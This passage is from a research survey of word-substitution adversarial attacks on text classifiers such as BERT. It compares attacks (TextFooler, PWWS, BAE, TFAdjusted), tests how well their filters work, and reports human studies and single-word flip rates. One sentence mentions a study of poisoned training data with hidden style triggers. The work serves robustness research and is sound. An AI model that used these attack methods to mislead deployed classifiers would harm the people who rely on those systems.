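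So HowNet's extra words apparently change a review's sentiment no more than the shorter lists do. That is useful for a sentiment test, but it is weak evidence about word sense, because a reader would give the same sentiment label whether the woman broke a pie dish or a ham dish. The attacks also used different search methods, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the candidate words. With the search method held fixed and several replacements allowed per sentence, changing the source of candidates from WordNet to HowNet raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 80.9% to 91.2%.

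### Substitutes that people suggest or accept

Research on lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a sentence, provides counts that don't depend on a dictionary of senses. McCarthy and Navigli (2007), in *SemEval-2007 Task 10*, used no fixed list of senses, to avoid favouring systems built on one. They chose 201 words with several meanings, found ten sentences for each, and asked five native speakers to suggest up to three substitutes per sentence. On average, two people had only 28% of their combined suggestions in common.

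CoInCo, a larger dataset, covers every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in whole news and fiction documents. In *What Substitutes Tell Us*, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014) asked six online workers per word for up to five substitutes that "would not change the meaning". They collected an average of 10.71 responses for each of 15,629 word occurrences, counting repeats when several workers suggested the same substitute.

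*Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) asked people to judge candidate substitutes, because people can't recall every word they would accept. For 1,132 word occurrences from CoInCo, the team combined the substitutes already suggested there with entries from a Roget's thesaurus, which gave an average of 60.7 candidates per occurrence. Three people judged whether they would consider using each candidate if they were writing the sentence. If at least one said yes, seven more people judged it.

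| Dataset | What counts as a substitute | Average number per word |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2007 | At least one of five people suggested it | 4.0 |
| CoInCo | At least one of six people suggested it | 7.2 |
| SWORDS | At least one judge would use it | 21.4 |
| SWORDS | More than half of the judges would use it | 4.1 |

The averages in the table come from Lee and colleagues and count each distinct substitute once. The two SWORDS rows differ fivefold only because they require different numbers of judges to agree. The substitutes people think of also differ from the ones they accept when asked to judge. Only one of the six CoInCo workers thought of "district" for "zone" in a sentence about a free-trade zone in Dubai, but 90% of the SWORDS judges would use it. Four workers suggested "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but no judge would use it. In all, 75.7% of the CoInCo suggestions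 did not get approval from a majority of judges.

An average of 4.1 accepted substitutes is about 19 times the 0.22 matched-sense synonyms that Chiang and Lee found among 30 embedding neighbours. Much of this gap probably comes from using WordNet as the standard. Kremer and colleagues looked up CoInCo's single-word suggestions in WordNet and found that only 9.4% were synonyms of the original word in any sense. About 20% were broader or narrower terms, such as "dog" for "dachshund". Another 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original word. Yet when the researchers checked the suggestions for ten common words by hand, they judged only 38 of 1,398 to be wrong.

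In Chiang and Lee's audit, 4.1% of the embedding neighbours are synonyms in any sense. The share for people's suggestions is 9.4%, only about twice as high. At that rate, the 7.2 suggestions per word in CoInCo would include roughly 0.7 WordNet synonyms. People's suggestions would therefore also score poorly in such an audit, which suggests that the measure is too narrow.

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they had no human ratings of the "none of these" group. They argue that a substitute must at least be a WordNet synonym, and that even a synonym with the matching sense can clash with the words around it. Their published candidates give this argument mixed support. For "team" in a headline about a private spaceflight team, the embedding list includes "appliance", "chore" and "computers", none of which fits. But BERT's list with the word visible includes "crew", "group" and "firm", and its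 list for "sets" in "sets launch date" includes "announces". Many readers would probably accept some of these, whether or not WordNet lists them as synonyms.

Other differences also widen the gap. The audit counts only substitutes that appear among 30 candidates, while SWORDS draws on both a thesaurus and people's suggestions. Of the substitutes accepted in SWORDS, 42.5% came only from the thesaurus and 21.5% only from people. The audit also covers whatever words TextFooler replaced in news items, including names such as "Canada", which have few substitutes.

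However, the SWORDS question is more lenient about meaning than a substitution test should be, because an author might use a word with a slightly different meaning. In "It's very reassuring", 80% of the judges would use "extraordinarily" for "very", which makes the praise stronger and could reasonably change a sentiment classifier's score a little. Some of the 4.1 accepted substitutes are therefore not strict synonyms.

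This evidence does not justify the swaps that PWWS made. Kremer and colleagues matched each list of people's suggestions for a noun or verb to the WordNet sense that fitted it best, where one existed. Among the suggestions related to the original word in WordNet, 19% for nouns and 25% for verbs belonged to a different sense. This method understates how often people choose the wrong sense, because their suggestions determine which sense counts as right. Still, the PWWS audit classed nearly 80% of synonyms as the wrong sense, and that difference seems too large for the method to explain.

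Matching the sense is only a rough guide to which substitutes fit, though. When a noun or verb occurred repeatedly in CoInCo in the same sense, about two of the six or seven suggested substitutes were common to all its occurrences. When the senses differed, only about 0.4 were. For "charge", meaning a person in someone's care, the suggestions included "protégé" in one sentence and "underling" in another. WordNet gives both occurrences the same sense and therefore the same synonyms.

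Some of the variation arises because annotators don't think of every word that fits. One phrase about "business transactions" occurs twice in CoInCo, and all ten substitutes listed for "business" fit both times, but only three are in both lists. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) examines cases where none of a model's top three suggestions appeared in a benchmark's answers, and finds that the suggestions often suited the context anyway. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) also concludes that a mismatch with the human annotations can't be treated as an error. But not every unlisted word fits. McCarthy and Navigli had three new people rate a sample of substitutes, and the raters judged 72% of the computer systems' suggestions bad, compared with 22% of the human ones.

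The number of single-word replacements available to a test depends heavily on the standard for accepting a substitute. About 44% of the running words in the CoInCo documents are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. At that rate, a 234-word movie review has about 103 such words. With 4.1 accepted substitutes per word, the review has about 420 single replacements that most people would consider using. With an estimated 0.6 to 0.7 matched-sense WordNet synonyms per word, it has only 60 to 70. The embedding rule of Jia and colleagues, which ignores word sense but applies a language-model filter, allows between 103 and about 260 replacements in their median review. For a 17-word sentence from SST-2, the same arithmetic gives about 30 replacements by human judgement and about five by WordNet.

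## How many alternatives survive checks on the whole sentence

Even a matched-sense synonym can break the grammar of a sentence or clash with the words beside it, so most attacks filter their candidates.

A part-of-speech filter should keep nouns out of places that need verbs. PWWS has no such filter, so the noun "bailiwick" could replace the verb "study". A language-model filter, such as the one Jia and colleagues use, removes words that are improbable in their position. This filter can't detect a change of meaning, because "bad" is about as probable as "good" before "film".

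A sentence encoder should catch changes of meaning. It turns a passage into one vector, and the filter rejects a swap if the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after it is below a set minimum. The usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), but the minimum varies widely. TextFooler requires 0.878, while BAE requires 0.936 and BERT-Attack 0.2, though both take their candidates from BERT. TextFooler and BAE compare only the replaced word and the seven words on either side of it. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which applies thousands of hand-written rules, should catch errors such as wrong verb endings.

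Attacks published in 2026 still differ in what they filter. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) discards candidates with the wrong part of speech and combines the other checks into a weighted score. The number of changed words counts for 50%, USE similarity for 25%, new grammar errors for 15% and fluency for 10%, so a good result on one check can offset a bad result on another. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) picks words whose vectors suit the four words on either side, with no limit on part of speech or similarity of meaning. In its best case, this attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, but it changed almost twice as many words as BAE did.

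### Tests of the filters

Chiang and Lee tested whether the filters separate good substitutes from bad ones, using AG News items that TextFooler had altered. They began with the cosine similarity between the original word and its substitute in the counter-fitted embedding. For each kind of bad substitute, they used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well a minimum cosine similarity separates it from matched-sense synonyms. Precision is the share of words passing the filter that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that pass. The area summarises both over all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

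The filter separated antonyms almost perfectly, with an area of 0.980, as expected after counter-fitting. It also did well against random words (0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones). But it scored only 0.627 against synonyms of another sense, so no threshold reliably removes "urge" as a substitute for "recommend" without also removing many good substitutes. Against inflected and derived forms it scored 0.433, which is worse than chance. Words such as "recommends" tend to lie closer to "recommend" than its true synonyms do, so a stricter threshold tends to remove the synonyms first.

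Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder by replacing one to ten words per item, using only one kind of substitute in each item. Even with random common words as substitutes, the USE similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms reduced the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and inflected forms reduced it least. Results for other encoders were similar. Similarity falls as more words change, so a fixed minimum has the least effect when only one word changes, and a single-substitution test can hardly rely on this filter.

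LanguageTool did poorly too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to forms that are always wrong. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. Even if each reported error was a different changed verb, it missed at least 78% of the changed verbs.

These failures compound each other because a strict word-similarity limit favours inflected forms of the original word, these forms barely change the sentence encoder's output, and the grammar checker misses most of the wrong ones.

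### Stricter limits and fewer flips

Morris and colleagues set their limits by showing crowd workers original and altered texts side by side and asking whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten workers judged each pair. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". LanguageTool also found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

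Morris and colleagues used another round of human ratings to choose TFAdjusted's minimum sentence similarity. They kept the minimum cosine similarity between words at 0.9 and generated texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, so it isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.878 for USE. TFAdjusted applies the word and sentence limits and also checks grammar with LanguageTool.

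The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded against BERT. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and MNLI is a broader collection of sentence pairs like those in SNLI.

| Attack success rate (%) | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
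| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

Most of the drop comes from the word limit. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though the sentence limit and the grammar checker still applied. That fits Chiang and Lee's finding that both checks are weak.

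The number of queries the attack made to the classifier gives a rough estimate of how many substitutes survive. On MR, where a snippet has about 20 words, TFAdjusted made 27.1 queries on average. TextFooler's search first uses about one query per word to rank the words by importance, which leaves around six for trying substitutes, or about 17 if the ranking skips function words. Nearly nine in ten searches failed, and a failed search tries almost every admissible substitute. So a snippet probably has between six and 17 admissible substitutes, fewer than one per word. The earlier estimates, scaled to 20 words, are about 36 by human judgement and six by WordNet.

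Searching more thoroughly with the genetic algorithm, under the same limits, raised the success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%, though it used more than 160 times as many queries.

Some single-word flips survive checks on the whole sentence. BERT gave a score of 60.8% for negative to a review that credited a film with "some clever bits" but called it "only partly satisfying". TextFooler flipped the rating by changing "bits" to "smithereens". TFAdjusted flipped it with "traits", which is still a little odd but far closer in meaning. This was TFAdjusted's only success in a random sample of ten attempts, and BERT's original margin was small, about 22 points.

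Not all the surviving substitutes are synonyms. When Chiang and Lee read TFAdjusted's output, they often found verbs in the wrong form, as expected from their tests of the filters. If such a substitution flips the prediction, the classifier has still made a mistake, because a wrong verb ending rarely turns praise into criticism. But the flip shows that the classifier is sensitive to inflection rather than to the choice between two synonyms.

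### The argument that BERT is robust

Hauser, Meng and colleagues raise a stronger objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had crowd workers rate individual swaps from four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. Some workers saw only the two words, and others saw the swap inside an 11-word fragment.

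| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS loses the most when the context is visible, as one would expect if many of its synonyms have the wrong sense. BAE has the strictest sentence limit of the four and the lowest ratings. Its words come from BERT's predictions and often suit the sentence, but they mean something different from the words they replace.

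Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole attacks are valid, counting an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If each swap is independently valid with probability p, an attack that changes i words is valid with probability pⁱ. For TextFooler, p = 0.24, which gives 24% for one changed word, 6% for two and about 1% for three. Averaging over the number of words changed in each successful attack gives an estimate of about 4% valid for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning rests on these estimates.

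That range is a poor guide to single substitutions. When b = 1, no probabilities are multiplied, so the invalid share is 1 − p, or 76% for TextFooler and 97% for BAE. These figures are also rough, because the rated swaps came mostly from attacks that changed several words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, only 26% of its successful attacks on Yelp and 11% on AG News changed one or two words.

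They also found that TextFooler's sentence similarity check compares each new version of the text with the previous one, so a series of small changes can pass the check and still take the text far from the original. Comparing every version with the original instead, at nearly the same thresholds, cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. This problem can't affect a test that replaces only one word, because the previous version is the original.

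Hauser and colleagues consider Morris and colleagues' limits too strict because a minimum cosine chosen so that people agree on average also removes many swaps that people find acceptable. They tried intermediate limits instead. With a minimum of 0.8 between words and 0.9 between passages, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5% of AG News items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the research on attacks suggests.

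The conclusion holds for the published success rates, which clearly depended on bad substitutes, but it is less clear how far it holds for BERT itself. Stricter limits remove good substitutes along with bad ones, which lowers the success rate against any classifier. Separating the two effects would require the share of valid swaps that change the prediction, which cannot be worked out from a success rate per text.

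Hauser and colleagues count a flip as valid only if the swap preserves meaning. However, if a swap changes a review's meaning but not its sentiment, the classifier is still wrong to change its answer.

### Whether readers keep the label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, provide the best evidence on whether altered texts keep their labels. They showed 378 people texts of up to 50 words from three review datasets. Some texts were unaltered, and others had been altered by one of nine attacks and had fooled a classifier. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

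The share of correct labels varied widely between attacks. For four of them, including TextFooler (85.9%) and the attack by Jia and colleagues (84.2%), it was not significantly lower than for unaltered text. All four take their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. PWWS, which uses WordNet, scored 74.8%, and Zang and colleagues' HowNet attack scored 63.5%. The three attacks based on language models scored between 55.4% and 71.1%. Guessing would give about 50%.

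Most of the prediction changes TextFooler causes are real classification errors, even though few of its word swaps preserve meaning. Participants gave the altered texts an average score of 2.11 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning, and gave TextFooler's texts 2.47. These changes can therefore show that a sentiment classifier is unreliable without showing that replacing a word with a synonym changes its predictions.

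Changing fewer words made the texts look less suspicious, but it did not make participants more likely to keep the original label, perhaps because an attack that changes only one or two words picks the ones that carry the sentiment. Overall, participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. They reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

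*Double Perturbation* (2021) measures how a synonym substitution alone affects the label people give a text. Annotators labelled texts before and after the substitution, and their answer stayed the same for 85% of original texts and 71% of texts that an attack had first rewritten to make them vulnerable to the substitution. Some of the changed answers on the other 15% of original texts are probably noise, since people don't always label an unclear review the same way twice.

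Human ratings depend heavily on the question asked. *Is BERT Really Robust?* had judges call each pair of texts similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, and TextFooler's texts scored 0.91 out of 1 on MR. When Morris and colleagues asked directly about meaning, TextFooler's MR texts averaged 3.37 out of 5, between "not sure" and "agree". Morris and colleagues suggest that people call two passages similar when most of the words match. Clear instructions also matter. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences.

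People also have trouble finding good substitutions. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words by hand and changed the classifier's prediction in about half of the cases. Other readers found the results about as natural and grammatical as the output of automated attacks. Some awkwardness may be unavoidable when only word swaps are allowed.

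Readers may not notice synonym substitutions in a long document. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Even readers who knew that someone had tampered with a paper had difficulty finding the paragraph with the substitutions.

### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models as judges. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), ChatGPT and English teachers rated the fluency and meaning of texts from TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. ChatGPT was more lenient than the teachers but still rated the altered texts well below unaltered ones. ChatGPT and the teachers both preferred BAE's texts, the opposite of Hauser and colleagues' ranking. Hauser and colleagues had highlighted the replaced word for their workers, which made a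 fluent word with the wrong meaning hard to overlook.

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and two human evaluators agreed on which attack's texts were the most natural. *Q-FAKER* (2025) also uses ChatGPT and four human raters to judge its altered texts.

Guo and colleagues had both GPT-4o and ten volunteers label texts from five attacks on BERT, so GPT-4o's labels can be compared with human ones.

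| Share given the original label (%) | MR, GPT-4o | MR, people | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1 | 66.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| LeapAttack | 65.5 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4 | 65.2 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| LBA | 66.2 | 70.4 | 91.9 | 90.6 |

The two never differ by more than 4.2 points, although the people labelled texts from attacks with a larger query budget. GPT-4o was right on 91.5% of unaltered MR snippets, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by at least 25 points. On IMDB, all the attacks except HLA lowered it by less than five points. Short snippets have few other words to make the sentiment clear after a bad swap, so a flip on MR needs more checking than one on IMDB.

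GPT-4o and people can have similar averages and still disagree on individual texts. GPT-4o may also misread an altered review for the same reason as the classifier under test. When Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o model directly, they changed its answer on 71.7% of MR snippets. If GPT-4o gives an altered review a different label from the original, that can mean that the swap changed the sentiment or that GPT-4o misread the text.

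Automatic similarity scores cannot replace either kind of judge. In Hauser and colleagues' data, swaps with higher USE similarity were more likely to be valid. But *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) found no strong correlation between USE scores and human annotations on SST-2. That paper tested poisoned training examples that use writing style as a hidden trigger, so its result may not apply to single-word swaps.

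## How often replacing one word changes the prediction

Some predictions flip even when hardly any reader would question the substitute. A convolutional network trained on IMDB correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. When Jia and colleagues replaced "found" with "discovered", the network classified the review as positive, although the word "worse" was still there.

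Huang and colleagues found similar flips in a convolutional network trained on SST. The network classified "the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" as positive, but as negative when "gives" replaced "provides". Its prediction for a sentence about a film that "fails loudly in execution" changed from negative to positive when "aloud" replaced "loudly". This example is weaker because "fails aloud" is odd English, though the sentence still isn't praise.

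These examples show that such flips exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers were looking for failures. Studies measure frequency in different ways. Some report the share of texts with at least one flip, some the share of words in a text whose replacement can cause a flip, and some the share of all possible replacements that cause one. The results can differ enormously for the same classifier, because a text with thousands of possible replacements counts as flipped under the first measure if just one of them changes the prediction.

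Even a prediction with a wide margin can change when words are replaced. In 92% of the reviews that a genetic attack flipped, Jia and colleagues' network had originally given the correct class a probability above 70%, over 40 points more than the other class. But the attack could change many words in a review (15 in one case), so a single replacement may rarely change such a prediction.

### Exhaustive search over synonym sets

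Huang and colleagues tried every way of replacing up to three words in a sentence with words from their synonym sets, which lowered accuracy on SST from 84.8% to 69.8%. Some such change therefore flipped the network's prediction for 17.7% (15.0/84.8) of the sentences it had classified correctly.

The share can't be higher at b = 1, because the variants with up to three replacements include every single replacement. So for this network and these synonyms, replacing one word can change the prediction for fewer than one in five correctly classified sentences. This is far below the success rates of 70% and more that many attacks reach, but these synonym sets offer at most 48 substitutes for any SST sentence, and presumably far fewer for most.

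The same experiment shows how much an ordinary search misses. Huang and colleagues also ran HotFlip, which uses the network's derivatives to estimate which replacements would harm its predictions most. They repeated the comparison for typing errors, using networks that read characters instead of words.

| | SST, up to 3 words | SST, up to 3 characters | AG News, up to 2 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
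| Largest number of versions of a text | 5,136 | 1,436,026 | 260,282 |
| Accuracy on unaltered texts (%) | 84.8 | 79.8 | 89.5 |
| Accuracy after HotFlip (%) | 71.3 | 36.5 | 75.4 |
| Accuracy after exhaustive search (%) | 69.8 | 10.3 | 65.1 |
| Share of vulnerable texts that HotFlip found (%) | 90 | 62 | 58 |

HotFlip missed 10% of the vulnerable sentences when the sets were small and about 40% when they were large. It missed both the "provides" and "loudly" sentences.

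### Every word in the vocabulary

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024; final version published in *Expert Systems*, 2025). They tried every word in a classifier's vocabulary at every position in a text, one replacement at a time, without requiring the new word to be close to the old one.

Let D⁺ be the set of texts that the classifier gets right, and V its vocabulary. The results fill a table A with one row per text and one column per word. The entry A(i, j) is 1 if word j flips text i from at least one position, and 0 if it can't flip the text from any position. The flip capability of word j is the share of ones in its column,

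κ(wⱼ) = (1/|D⁺|) Σᵢ A(i, j).

Single-word robustness, ρ, is the share of zeros in the whole table,

ρ = 1 − (1/(|D⁺| |V|)) Σⱼ Σᵢ A(i, j).

The inner sum divided by |D⁺| is just κ(wⱼ), which gives

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σⱼ κ(wⱼ).

In other words, ρ is one minus the average flip capability of the vocabulary.

Filling in the table takes a lot of computing. Xu and colleagues ignored punctuation and word fragments, which left about 20,000 possible replacement words, so a 20-word MR snippet has 400,000 single replacements. They spent 197 hours of graphics-processor time on AG News and 115 on MR. At 720 and 415 seconds per text, that is about 1,000 texts from each dataset.

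| BERT, all replacements tried | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Flip capability that 95% of words reach or exceed | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Flip capability that the top 0.1% of words reach | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Average flip capability | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Single-word robustness, ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

Almost any word can therefore flip a fair number of texts. The same averages also mean that about 1,800 of the 20,000 words can flip a typical AG News item, and about 3,200 can flip a typical MR snippet.

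These figures cover replacement with any word, not just synonyms, and the resulting sentence need not make sense. A word counts as successful if it flips the prediction at any position, and an AG News item has about 43 words. The share of individual replacements that flip the prediction must therefore lie between 0.2% (9.1%/43) and 9.1% for AG News, and between roughly 0.8% and 16.2% for MR. The exact shares depend on how many positions work for each successful word, which Table A doesn't record.

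Some of the flips on MR are also correct, because most of the ten strongest words there are negatives such as "never", and putting "never" into a favourable sentence can make it unfavourable. This explanation rarely applies to AG News, where seven of the ten strongest words concern technology. "Linux" alone can flip 49% of the items, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a sports or business story doesn't become a technology story because one word changes to "Linux". The figures for AG News are therefore more worrying, even though they are lower, because nearly all of those flips are probably mistakes.

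Of the 1,000 words with the highest flip capability on MR, 516 are nouns, 330 are verbs and only 104 are adjectives, fewer than one might expect for reviews. On AG News, 899 of the top 1,000 are nouns.

Xu and colleagues also removed each of the ten strongest words from the texts that contained it. Accuracy on AG News hardly changed. On MR it dropped more, but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. So the classifier could often classify a text correctly without the word, even though it made mistakes when the word appeared where it didn't belong.

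The paper reports that each word in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary can flip about half of the texts, but many other words can flip the same texts. Chandler (2025), in the news report *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, therefore overstates the concentration in writing that these words could account for almost half of all the reversals in some applications. Even if each of them could flip every MR snippet, they would make up only 0.1/16.2, or 0.6%, of all the successful pairings of a word with a text.

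The exhaustive runs used training texts, which probably makes the classifier look more stable than it is on new texts. For other comparisons, Xu and colleagues used a faster estimate that checks only the most promising replacements. It misses some flips and so slightly overestimates ρ, giving 86.4% instead of 83.8% for BERT on MR. By this estimate, ρ drops from 86.4% on MR's training texts to 77.2% on its test texts, but only from 91.5% to 90.1% on AG News.

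| Estimated ρ on test texts (%) | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.1 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 71.4 |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 91.6 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, a successor to BERT | 92.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 72.7 |

The dataset matters more than the model here. This BERT classifier is 94.5% accurate on a hate-speech dataset but has the lowest ρ in its row, so accuracy is a poor guide to single-word robustness.

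### Single replacements that keep the sentence similar

Xu and colleagues next measured how many test texts they could flip by replacing one word while keeping the sentence similar to the original. They tried only 50 words with high flip capability and counted a flip only if the USE similarity between the two sentences stayed above 0.8. They flipped BERT's prediction on 82.7% of AG News items, 93.5% of MR snippets, 82.1% of SST-2 sentences and 92.1% of the hate-speech texts.

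A classifier with a ρ of 90% on AG News can still have a flip for more than 80% of the texts, because ρ averages over all words, while the success rate is the share of texts for which at least one word changes the prediction. If every row of the table A had ones in 9% of its columns, ρ would be 91% and every text would have a flip. If 9% of the rows were full of ones and the rest had none, ρ would again be 91%, but only 9% of the texts would have a flip.

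Chiang and Lee found that even random common words tend to pass a similarity limit of 0.8, so the similarity filter is weaker than it seems. The test does not require the new word to be a neighbour or a synonym of the old one.

Human raters give a better idea of whether these flips are errors. Xu and colleagues sampled 100 texts per dataset whose predictions TextFooler, CLARE and their own single-word test had all flipped. CLARE is an attack that takes its candidates from a language model and can insert or merge words as well as replace them. Two workers saw each altered text with a label and said whether they agreed with the label.

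| Share of ratings that agree with the original label (%) | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80 | 69 |
| CLARE | 82 | 83 |
| Single-word test | 87 | 93 |

If these shares held for all the flipped texts, changing a single word would cause a real classification error in about 72% of the AG News items and 87% of the MR snippets. The MR figure is surprisingly high for a dataset where the strongest words are mostly negatives. When several altered versions of a text changed the prediction, Xu and colleagues kept the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency, which may have favoured mild changes. Workers may also agree too readily with a label that is already on the screen. They rated similarity at an average of 3.47 out of 5 for AG News, between "not sure" and "agree", so in many of these errors the new word isn't a synonym of the original.

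### One-word successes of ordinary attacks

Attacks that can change several words often need to change only one. Xu and colleagues counted how often one word was enough in three attacks on BERT.

| | AG News, success rate (%) | Of which one word (%) | MR, success rate (%) | Of which one word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 49.2 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 66.6 |
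| CLARE | 84.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 66.2 |

One of the researchers told Chandler that most of the altered sentences differed by a single word. In this table, that is true only of BAE and CLARE on MR. MR snippets are about half as long as AG News items, so each word probably has more influence on the prediction.

TextFooler is the most relevant of the three because it takes its candidates from counter-fitted neighbours. Multiplying its success rate by the one-word share shows that replacing one word flips the prediction for 11.1% of AG News items and 35.6% of MR snippets. These figures are lower bounds for TextFooler's own candidates, because it doesn't test every word on its own. If no substitute for the most important word flips the prediction, TextFooler keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label, then moves on to the next word without testing whether changing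 that word alone would be enough.

In Hauser and colleagues' study, raters accepted only 24% of TextFooler's substitutes in context. If the same share of the one-word successes used acceptable substitutes, TextFooler would flip the prediction with one acceptable substitution for about 3% of AG News items and 9% of MR snippets. These estimates are crude, partly because a text whose substitute was unacceptable may have an acceptable one that also flips the prediction but that TextFooler never tried. Still, the MR figure is close to the 10.6% success rate of TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, although TFAdjusted is allowed to change more than one word.

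### The maximal safe radius

A different approach measures how far a word's vector can move before the prediction changes. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, treat a text x as a sequence of word vectors and choose a set I of positions that may change. The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which the network N satisfies

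N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ that differs from x only at the positions in I and has ‖x_I − x′_I‖ ≤ ε,

where N(x) stands for the predicted class and x_I for the vectors at those positions. For a single replacement, I contains one position.

No known method computes this radius exactly for networks of realistic size in reasonable time, so La Malfa and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds instead. A replacement that changes the prediction gives an upper bound, because the radius must be smaller than the distance between the old word and the new one. For a lower bound, they enclose each of the network's activation functions between two straight lines and calculate which outputs are possible for a whole region of inputs. If the predicted class is the same throughout the region, no word inside it can change the prediction. The region also contains many points that don't correspond to any word,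 so more words may be safe than the method can prove.

If the lower bound at a position exceeds the diameter of the embedding (the distance between its two farthest points), no replacement word there can change the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues proved that some IMDB reviews are stable in this way at every position, but they don't report how many. Even swapping "excellent" for "terrible" would not change the prediction for these reviews. This needn't be a defect, because a review of up to 100 words usually contains other evidence of the writer's opinion.

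These proofs concern small convolutional networks whose word vectors had few dimensions and were learned during training on the task. The average lower bound on IMDB was 2.13 (67% of the diameter) with 10-dimensional vectors, but only 0.13 (2%) with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. A small lower bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the straight-line approximation may be too loose.

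La Malfa and colleagues looked for replacements that actually changed the prediction among the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words in the embedding, whereas most attacks consider only eight or 50. They kept replacements with a suitable part of speech. One AG News item reported that Dell was leaving the low-end consumer PC market in China. The network classified it as science and technology with 53% confidence, but as world news when "U.S." replaced "China". The two words aren't synonyms, but the story is about a computer maker in both versions.

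The search found a flip for 47 of the 48 words in that item. The network classified an item about a Dutch music-download retailer with 86% confidence, and the search found no flip for any of its 42 words. In a sports item classified with 75% confidence, it found flips for three of the 33 words. For example, replacing "championship" with "wrestling" changed the prediction to "world".

| Networks with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors | IMDB | AG News | SST |
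|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with a single-word flip (%) | 39.7 | 22.4 | 81.1 |
| Words whose replacement can flip the text (%) | 5.1 | 10.8 | 37.4 |
| Texts flipped by replacing two words (%) | 43.8 | 31.4 | 89.4 |
| Texts flipped by replacing four words (%) | 57.5 | 37.0 | 97.6 |

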